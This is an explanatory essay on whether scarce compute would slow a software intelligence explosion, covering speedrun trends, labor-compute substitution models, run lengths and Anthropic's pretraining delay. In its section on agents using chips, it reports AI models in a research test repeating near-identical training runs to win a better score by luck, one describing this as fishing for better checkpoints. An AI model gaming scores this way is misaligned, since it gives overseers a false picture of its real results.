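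The record started at 45 minutes in May 2024. Muon, a new method for updating the model's weights during training, cut it from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and a set of changes to the model's design later cut it from 22.3 to 15.2, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). By January 2025 it was about 3 minutes. It then hardly moved for half a year before falling another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A few records came only from newer versions of the programming library, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes most of the speedup to runs needing fewer operations, and a small part to better use of the chips.

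In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in one step by giving the model hints retrieved from a store of short word sequences. A run now takes about a four-hundredth of the original time, and at $2 per GPU-hour its cost has fallen from $12 to 3 cents. Eight chips running nonstop for a year could complete about 11,700 runs at the original speed and 4.7 million at the current speed, ignoring the time between runs.

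That is an improvement of about twelvefold a year, or just under sixfold without Brunborg's record, so a single idea makes a big difference to the trend. The cost of matching the original GPT-2 has fallen much more slowly. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's calculation that it fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall.

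When each run takes little compute, researchers can do many more experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A small gain is unsurprising because people had already worked hard on this target, but it does show that progress needn't grow in proportion to the number of experiments.

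The speedrun is also very different from a near-frontier experiment. Some of its discoveries do carry over to larger scales, and developers have used Muon in much larger models such as Kimi K2. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the compute used by a test at 1% of the frontier grew nearly 50-fold while the speedrun became 400 times faster.

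### Did scarcer near-frontier experiments slow progress?

Davidson has two replies to skeptics who think near-frontier experiments are the real limit. First, laboratories may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the compute in a frontier training run, though this depends on how well small runs predict large ones. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years. Forethought argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't.

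Recent data supports the claim about the world's supply of compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, with the compute used in frontier runs growing fivefold a year, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would halve every year.

It is less clear that the leading laboratories have run short of compute for experiments. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and a dollar buys about 49% more computing each year. Its total compute, including what it uses to serve users, has therefore probably grown about sixfold a year, slightly faster than the compute used in frontier training runs. At OpenAI, R&D compute grew between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while the final training run shrank. If laboratories keep their results secret, their own supply of experiments matters more than the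 world's, and that supply may have grown recently.

The claim that progress hasn't slowed is also hard to verify. Epoch AI's older estimate is an average over many years, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the pace could easily have halved without the estimate showing it. Growth in training runs may also have hidden a slowdown, because some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, and their added benefit looks like new progress when companies have only trained bigger models.

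More researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. Tadepalli estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.3-fold a year. If the number of near-frontier experiments did halve each year, research effort would still have risen by 7% a year in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, because the square root of 0.5 × 2.3 is 1.07. At ρ = −0.4, starting from a balance between the two inputs, research effort would have fallen by half within three years. Davidson's argument is therefore strong evidence against a tight bottleneck but very weak evidence against a mild one.

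The mild version causes a different problem for skeptics. In the growth model, steady progress requires growing effort, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort grew by only 7%, r would be about 16. The central estimates that Tadepalli lists run from 0.8 to 4, and under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, an explosion requires only that r be above 2. If the number of near-frontier experiments instead stayed constant, r would be about 2.6, within that range but still above 2. A skeptic who thinks scarce near-frontier experiments would prevent an explosion must therefore assume either strong complementarity, which fits poorly with steady progress, or slower efficiency gains than most of the estimates suggest.

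Growth in total compute is another possible explanation for steady progress. Ho and Whitfill estimate that research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, which would have allowed many more small and medium-sized experiments even as near-frontier ones became scarce. Anyone who accepts this explanation largely accepts Davidson's point, since it implies that smaller experiments are useful. It also makes past progress a weaker guide to a software intelligence explosion. With hardware fixed, frontier runs would stop outgrowing the supply of chips, but laboratories would also lose the growth in compute that has let them run more experiments every year. Only better algorithms could make up for that loss.

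## How AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips

An AI researcher is a trained model running inference to read code and results, reason about them, and write plans and programs. Adding one therefore takes chips away from experiments, whereas hiring a person does not. The laboratory also needs the same stock of chips to train its final models and serve paying customers. If it can't get more, it has to decide how many to use for running AI researchers and how many for their experiments.

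### The best split

Suppose a laboratory has N chips for research and gives a share s of them to AI researchers, each of which occupies c chips. It then has sN/c researchers and (1−s)N chips for experiments. If AI does all the cognitive labor, Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas exponents give:

pace of software progress = (sN/c)^0.55 × ((1−s)N)^0.45

Moving a chip from experiments to AI researchers speeds up progress as long as 0.55/s is greater than 0.45/(1−s), where s is the share of chips running AI researchers. The two are equal at s = 0.55, so the laboratory should use 55% of its chips to run AI researchers. This split doesn't depend on c, the compute needed to run each one. Cutting c to a tenth multiplies the pace of progress by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, at every split, so the best split stays the same.

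With the CES function, the same calculation gives:

s/(1−s) = m × c^(1−σ)

Here m is a constant that depends on α and σ. If σ is below 1, a fall in c lowers s, because the laboratory soon has plenty of thinking, experiments become the scarce input, and it moves chips to them. If σ is above 1, the same fall raises s, because thinking now needs fewer chips and can replace experiments.

If a laboratory has 100,000 research chips and each AI researcher uses 10 of them, each researcher costs $20 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. At the 55% split, the laboratory runs 5,500 AI researchers on 55,000 chips and has 45,000 left for experiments. Every column of the table starts from this allocation, and the cost per researcher then falls.

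| Share of chips for AI researchers | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chips per researcher | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 chip per researcher | 39% | 45% | 55% | 68% |
| 100 researchers per chip | 15% | 28% | 55% | 87% |
| Pace in the last case (start = 1) | 9.4 | 17 | 45 | 158 |

Even in the first column, the number of AI researchers rises from 5,500 to about 1.45 million while their share of the chips falls. Sharing the hardware also raises the ceiling on progress. If AI researchers needed no chips at σ = 0.71, the laboratory could put all 100,000 chips into experiments, a one-time increase to 2.2 times the starting number, and the ceiling would be about 16 instead of 7.

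Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds experiment compute constant while AI labor grows in proportion to software, so it doesn't model how chips are divided between AI researchers and experiments. This makes no difference under Cobb-Douglas, where the optimal split is constant. But if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is below 1, the paper leaves out the chips that could move to experiments as AI researchers take less compute to run.

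Small departures from the best split matter little. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory that gives AI researchers 45% of its chips instead of 55% progresses only 2% more slowly. The best share is probably below 55%, because Greenblatt's exponent applies to faster researchers, while extra chips mostly let a laboratory run more of them. If doubling the number of researchers helped only as much as making all of them 1.4 times faster, the best share would be 38%.

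A company could also move chips from serving users to research. Serving users took under a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so diverting all of it would increase R&D compute by half at most. Research would speed up by the same proportion, but the company would lose the revenue that helps pay for its next chips.

### A model with AI researchers but no experiments

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) is the most detailed attempt to model research that runs on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, all the chips run AI researchers, which work alongside a fixed number of people on many different research tasks. The developer allocates the chips and people optimally across these tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work each chip does on those tasks. The tasks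 are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

An explosion needs progress in both capability and efficiency, since AI that becomes more capable but no more efficient only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli measures the returns to each as the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability doubles when the most research that people could support with unlimited AI labor doubles. For an explosion, both returns have to exceed 1.

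Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold). Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45.

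Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. The efficiency return was the lower one in 80% of the draws, and learning efficiency's growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

The model also leaves out experiment compute. If the number of experiments is fixed and labor's exponent is 0.55, efficiency returns have to exceed 1.8 instead of 1, and the published spread suggests that only about one draw in nine would. The calibration credits all past efficiency gains to growth in staff, although research compute was growing too. Counting Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 3.7-fold annual growth in research compute would lower the central estimate from 1.07 to about 0.87.

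If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labor, the threshold returns to 1, and 0.87 is close enough to 1 that the question remains unresolved. The 49% therefore applies to a laboratory that never runs short of experiments and is probably too high for a real one.

### What laboratories spend on AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference, but partial figures on inference use are public.

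The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts the median in late March at $14 a day, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person.

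These figures imply an average of at least $940 per researcher per day, even if the lower half used nothing. That is about $340 million a year for every thousand researchers. The true average could be far higher, because the top tenth's usage isn't public. Still, this minimum is small compared with the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. A day of the median researcher's inference also costs far less than the $35,000 for a test one ten-thousandth the size of the GPT-4.5 run.

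According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July, while the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used by its agents grew about 22-fold. The share must have started below 1% to grow 100-fold, so much of the increase reflects the start of adoption.

Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026, about 12% of R&D compute for AI-driven research, is the nearest thing to a measured split. Under Cobb-Douglas, if AI did all the thinking, the best share would be 55%, and a laboratory at 12% would be giving up about 40% of its possible pace. More likely, people still supplied most of the useful thinking. With a combined labor exponent of 0.55, 12% is the best share if AI accounts for about a ninth of labor's contribution. The share should then rise as AI takes over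 more of the work, whatever the value of σ, so rising spending on inference is not yet evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

Inference's share also affects whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues derive that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by γ times inference's share of all R&D spending, including salaries. γ measures the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them, and estimates from older studies range from 0.15 to 0.3. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a 15% increase per point, so inference would have to account for between half and all of R&D spending. Even the 9% they estimated from Anthropic's staff survey would imply a share of 30% to 60%, which is hard to reconcile with inference's 12% share of compute. Either the survey exaggerates the benefit or γ is out of date. Both are plausible,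 because Cunningham and colleagues distrust the survey and the range for γ combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

### Signs of a shortage

OpenAI's researchers haven't had to give up experiments to make room for agents. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, and the count doesn't measure how large the experiments were. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

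A security problem that summer showed more clearly how scarce the chips were. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) workloads that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that total use fell by only about 2%.

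Researchers evidently had other runs ready to fill the chips within days, as one would expect if experiments were queued. But a queue shows only that the waiting experiments have some value. The new runs may have been much less valuable than the ones they replaced. If so, a laboratory with fewer chips would lose little by dropping the new runs.

Customer demand adds to the competition for chips. In July, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for its models was growing faster than capacity. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, had produced several of the improvements that get more output from the same hardware. AI labor can therefore free some chips for experiments as well as occupy them.

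The choice between products and research has caused conflict at OpenAI. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources away from experimental work and toward the language models behind ChatGPT (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). "Experimental" here means long-term or exploratory, and the resources may have included staff and money as well as chips.

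### Thinking longer before running an experiment

An AI researcher can reduce the number of experiments it needs by using more inference on each one to check the plan, predict the result or read more of the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this trade-off directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models research problems and 40 hours on a single H100 chip, and had a separate agent write the code so that the models would differ only in how they chose and interpreted experiments. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 had to generate 200,000 tokens between experiments before it could go idle, unless the current experiment finished first.

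The model responded by making numerical predictions before seeing results, writing down criteria for stopping a run early and searching the literature much more widely. The experiment compute it needed to reach the same score fell by a factor of 1.38, but the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have reduced experiment compute at all.

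At this scale, the added thinking costs more than it saves, even if the central estimate is right. Going by the costs that Jaffe and Sherburn report, it cost roughly $140 per attempt and saved about $28 of the $100 spent on 40 hours of chip time. But the cost of thinking about an experiment needn't grow with the experiment's size. If the same thinking saved the same fraction of a larger budget, it would pay for itself once the experiments cost more than about $500. For a $3.5 million near-frontier experiment, $35,000 of inference is worth buying if it gives just over a 1% chance of showing that the run is unnecessary.

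How far this can go depends on how predictable the results are. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the score won't change) and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. These were all experiments on one chip, with clear scores. A surprise that appears only at large scale would be harder to predict.

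Planning can reduce the number of whole projects needed, as well as the number of single runs. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that counts planning against an agent's inference budget and aims to get competitive results from fewer complete research attempts.

AI agents left to themselves often use chips freely. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun and found that experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. The agents had continuous access to four H100 nodes, and METR thinks they ran many experiments inefficiently, so these figures don't show the best split between running agents and running experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000, to invent a new training method. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs to get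 a higher score by luck. One of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

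## Limits set by time: long training runs and work that must be done in order

Even a laboratory with chips to spare has to wait for its experiments to finish. An experiment using 1% of the compute of the GPT-4.5 training run could occupy 10,000 chips for a week or 1,000 chips for ten weeks. Economic models that measure experiments only in compute treat the two as equal, although researchers wait ten times as long in the second case. How much the wait matters depends on how far the laboratory can shorten it and on what else it can do in the meantime.

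### Why more chips don't always make a run faster

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and the software calculates which changes to the model's parameters would reduce the errors (the *gradient*), then adjusts the parameters slightly. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps of a run must be done in order. A run of 500,000 steps at 20 seconds each takes about 116 days. Engineers can shorten it only by using fewer steps or making each step faster.

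They can get by with fewer steps if each one uses a larger batch, spread over more chips. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient, but past some size the gradient is already reliable and more text adds little. Engineers call the size at which this sets in the *critical batch size*. A standard approximation is:

steps needed = S × (1 + C/B)

Larger batches let a training run finish in fewer steps, but only down to a minimum. A run at its critical batch size takes twice that minimum. With batches ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum, so it finishes in 55% of the time but processes 5.5 times as much text. If the GPT-4.5 run, which took 120 days and cost $350 million, had used exactly its critical batch size, ten times as many chips would have shortened it to 66 days and raised its cost to about $1.9 billion. Using even more chips to enlarge the batches further could not have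 brought it below 60 days.

The other option is to make each step faster by dividing the model's arithmetic among more chips. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step, because each layer needs the output of the previous one. Suppose a step consists of 8 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds of exchange. With eight times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 1 second but the exchange still takes at least 2, so the step is at most 3.3 times as fast.

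Getting more chips also takes time. According to Epoch AI, a company can rent enough chips for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's within hours or days, but buying tens of thousands takes roughly half a year.

### How long a run is worth making

Companies have mostly been lengthening their largest runs, since this gets more training out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025) found that training time across 38 large language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

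This can't continue for long, because a run that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the balance lies. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a date T and starts training at a date S. If the effective compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, and the laboratory commits to its chips and methods at the start, the run gets effective compute in proportion to:

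e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is greatest when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is shorter when progress is faster. At the rates Sevilla and colleagues used, better hardware alone gives g = 0.28 and a best run length of about 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms raises g to 0.82 and shortens the run to 1.2 years.

| What improves over time | Longest worthwhile run | Source |
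|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | Sevilla and colleagues (added in 2026) |
| Hardware and algorithms, at newer rates | 8.6 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 4.6 months | calculated from the formula |

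The estimate of 8.6 months assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. On that basis, Epoch AI expected runs to reach their maximum useful length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But its more recent best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which lowers the limit to 4.6 months. The GPT-4.5 run took an estimated three to five and a half months (90 to 165 days), so the longest runs may already have reached the limit.

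Practical problems shorten runs further. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers couldn't keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure. Uncertainty about future progress also makes it risky to commit chips for a year.

Months-long training runs may not slow a software intelligence explosion much, because the formula suggests that runs would get shorter as progress sped up. With fixed hardware and algorithms improving threefold a year, the best run length is 11 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would be 33 days. The shorter run needs no extra chips or larger batches because it does only a tenth of the computing. At the new pace, about eleven weeks of algorithmic progress would make up for the lost computing.

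### Reinforcement learning and the runs of 2026

These analyses treat training as one long run with methods chosen at the start. That describes *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, better than the later stages. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) notes that companies spend a growing share of compute on *post-training*, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that can reason and use tools. Much of this is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

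A company can therefore improve a model substantially without repeating its pretraining. It can also release a version partway through reinforcement learning and then continue training, so even if the run is very long, the company doesn't have to finish it before offering a better model.

But reinforcement learning has its own delay, because the model can learn from an attempt at a task only once the attempt is over. If an attempt takes ten hours, 200 rounds of attempts and updates take 83 days. More chips allow more attempts per round but don't make a round shorter. Laboratories can update the model while slow attempts are under way, though it then learns partly from attempts by an outdated version. This delay will matter more as companies train agents on longer tasks.

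Pretraining still matters. OpenAI published measurements of the error that 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, make when predicting a fixed set of code that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If better algorithms caused much of the acceleration, long pretraining runs now go out of date sooner. But larger runs also reduce the error, so the trend alone doesn't show how much the best length for a run has changed.

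### When thinking is fast and runs are slow

Amdahl's law gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research cycle consists of 30 days of thinking and coding followed by 30 days of running an experiment, and each cycle builds on the result of the last. Then p is one-half, and even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace.

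| | Thinking | Running | Whole cycle | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 3 days | 30 days | 33 days | 1.8 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 | 30 days | 30 days | 2 |
| Infinitely fast thinking, runs stopped after 10 days | 0 | 10 days | 10 days | 6 |
| Thinking and running both 10 times faster | 3 days | 3 days | 6 days | 10 |
| Infinitely fast thinking, 3-day runs | 0 | 3 days | 3 days | 20 |

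A ceiling of 2 is much lower than the ceilings of 6 and 32 in the economic models. Amdahl's law is the CES function with ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), if K stands for the speed of the runs and α for their share of the cycle. If research has to alternate strictly between thinking and 30-day runs, the limit would therefore be tighter than Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing implies.

But few experiments take that long. Even a near-frontier experiment can finish in a week on enough chips, and small tests take days. Automated researchers could also shorten runs, for example by stopping them early. The lower rows of the table show how much this would help.

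Faster thinking speeds up research less if researchers already do some of their thinking while the experiment runs. If they do half of it then, today's cycle takes 45 days instead of 60, and infinitely fast thinking speeds it up by a factor of only 1.5. If they do all of it during the run, faster thinking doesn't shorten the cycle at all. But if early results are good enough to launch the next experiment after 10 days, research moves at the same pace as if the run had stopped then.

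The law also describes only one line of work. With enough chips, a laboratory could pursue a hundred lines at once and get a hundred results every 30 days. How much this helps depends on how valuable a hundred simultaneous results are compared with a hundred that build on one another.

### Why a hundred researchers aren't a hundred times faster

If a hundred researchers each pick one of a hundred equally promising ideas without consulting each other, they will test only about 63 different ideas on average, because some will pick the same one. Coordination can prevent this duplication, but it takes time, and each additional researcher still gets a weaker idea because the best ones are taken first.

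If the outcome of one experiment determines which experiment should come next, a large staff has to wait for it just as a small one does. A laboratory can save some of this time by using more compute. If each result could lead to any of ten follow-up experiments, the laboratory can run all ten alongside the first experiment, together with the hundred that might come after those. It then learns in one round what would otherwise take three, but it needs 111 runs instead of 3. A shortage of chips therefore makes the time limit worse.

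Economists summarize these losses with the *parallelization exponent* λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth model. Multiplying the workforce by N multiplies its effect by N^λ. At λ = 1, 100 times as many researchers achieve 100 times as much per year. At λ = 0.7 they achieve 25 times as much, and at λ = 0.5 they achieve 10 times as much.

In Redwood Research's post on productivity at Anthropic, Greenblatt considers having X times as many similar employees (a *parallel labor acceleration* of X) much less useful than making the existing employees X times faster (a *serial labor acceleration* of X). With his exponent of 0.55 for labor, fixed compute and λ = 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers would speed up software progress 3.5-fold, while making the existing researchers 100 times faster would speed it up 12.6-fold.

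The evidence for the value of λ is weak, and 0.5 is a convenient assumption. One reason is that λ is hard to estimate from steady growth. In the growth model, software can improve at a constant rate only if λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of efficiency, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The historical record therefore gives the ratio r = λ/β but not λ itself. Research that parallelizes well but runs out of easy ideas quickly can produce the same growth as research that parallelizes poorly but runs out of them slowly.

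In the version of the model without experiments, changing λ while holding r fixed changes how long an explosion takes but not whether one occurs. In the earlier example, with r = 1.25 and λ = 1, the explosion takes about eight times as long as the first doubling of efficiency. With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the explosion takes about fifteen times as long as the first doubling.

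Unlike new staff, AI researchers can avoid some of these losses. One that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, even if it thinks no faster than a person. The extra hours count as serial speed, so λ doesn't reduce the gain. A laboratory can also run fewer AI researchers at higher speed on the same chips. But copies of one model may be more likely than people to have the same idea, which would lower λ.

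### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

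The effect is far smaller in a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is small because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic can keep looking for better algorithms and use whatever it finds in the run that starts in January. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes this mechanism for a proposed cap on how well pretrained models may predict text. Discoveries accumulate unused under the cap, so a company can catch up very quickly once the cap no longer applies to it. A company can also continue post-training the models it already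 has. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could make these models as good as the best human AI researchers.

A laboratory does lose the new model's help with research. Two to three days is about 6% of 42 days, so the estimate is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic's research went 6% more slowly for six weeks without that help.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple scenarios for a pause. In one, the laboratory catches up to where it would have been, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a six-week pause leaves it six weeks behind. AI Impacts expects an outcome somewhere in between. The AI Futures Project's estimate is very close to the first scenario, which makes sense if algorithmic research can continue without a new frontier run. If researchers needed the new model to test their next ideas,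 the delay would be much closer to six weeks.

A delay has a larger effect if it recurs with every model. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delays accumulate because each wait holds up the help that one model gives in building the next. They stay fairly small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

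Anthropic's delay probably won't provide a clean test of these estimates. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to post-training anyway. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment projects. If its next model is late or weaker than expected, either the postponed run or these reassignments could be the cause.

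## Statistical estimates of how far labor can replace compute

A single event like Anthropic's delay reveals little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Economists usually infer σ from what companies buy as prices change. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive while wages stay the same. A company that wants its research as cheaply as possible will then use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more:

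ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

K/L is compute per researcher, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 0.5, halving the price of compute raises compute per researcher by 41%. That increase is too small to offset the lower price, so compute's share of the budget falls. If σ is 2, the same price cut quadruples compute per researcher, and compute's share rises. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same.

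The method fails if something else moves prices and purchases together. For instance, better research tools could both raise researchers' wages and let each researcher use more chips, which would look like substitution. Economists therefore look for an *instrument*, an outside influence on prices that affects purchases only through prices.

### The estimate from manufacturing

Epoch AI took its figure of 0.7 for labor and capital from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which built the estimate up from data on individual US plants and found that it had been stable since 1970. The published version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and finds a slight decline. The lower end would count much more heavily against a software intelligence explosion, because at σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labor could only double the pace of research.

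These figures combine two responses to higher wages. Plants replace workers with machines, and production moves to plants that already rely more on machines. In *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, Raval (2018) used differences in local wages to estimate the elasticity within plants at only 0.3 to 0.5. Something similar to the movement between plants may happen in AI research, because a laboratory short of chips can switch to ideas that need fewer of them. Davidson and the skeptics disagree about how much room laboratories have to do this, and data on factories can't settle the question.

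The usefulness of capital also depends more on how well it is used in AI research than in manufacturing. A stamping press makes about the same number of parts however clever its operator is, but a laboratory can learn much more from a well-chosen experiment than from a badly chosen one. This suggests a higher σ in AI research, although some results may only appear in large runs, which suggests a lower one. The manufacturing estimates are a reason to take complementarity seriously, but they are very weak evidence of how strong it is in AI research.

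### Four AI companies from 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Much of it is guesswork:

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
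| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites and news for the rest | Salary is a constant 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental rates per operation for the chips each company probably used | Owning chips costs about as much as renting |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by company and year | A year with no major model equals the year before |
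| Research compute | One-third of training compute | A ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every company and year |

Whitfill and Wu then fitted the equation above to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list add up to only 25.) They gave each company its own constant, so the estimate relies on changes within each company over time. The baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

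Their second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. Working through the same cost calculation adds a term for training compute, T:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1−σ) × ln(T)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers contributes nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

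Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
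| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

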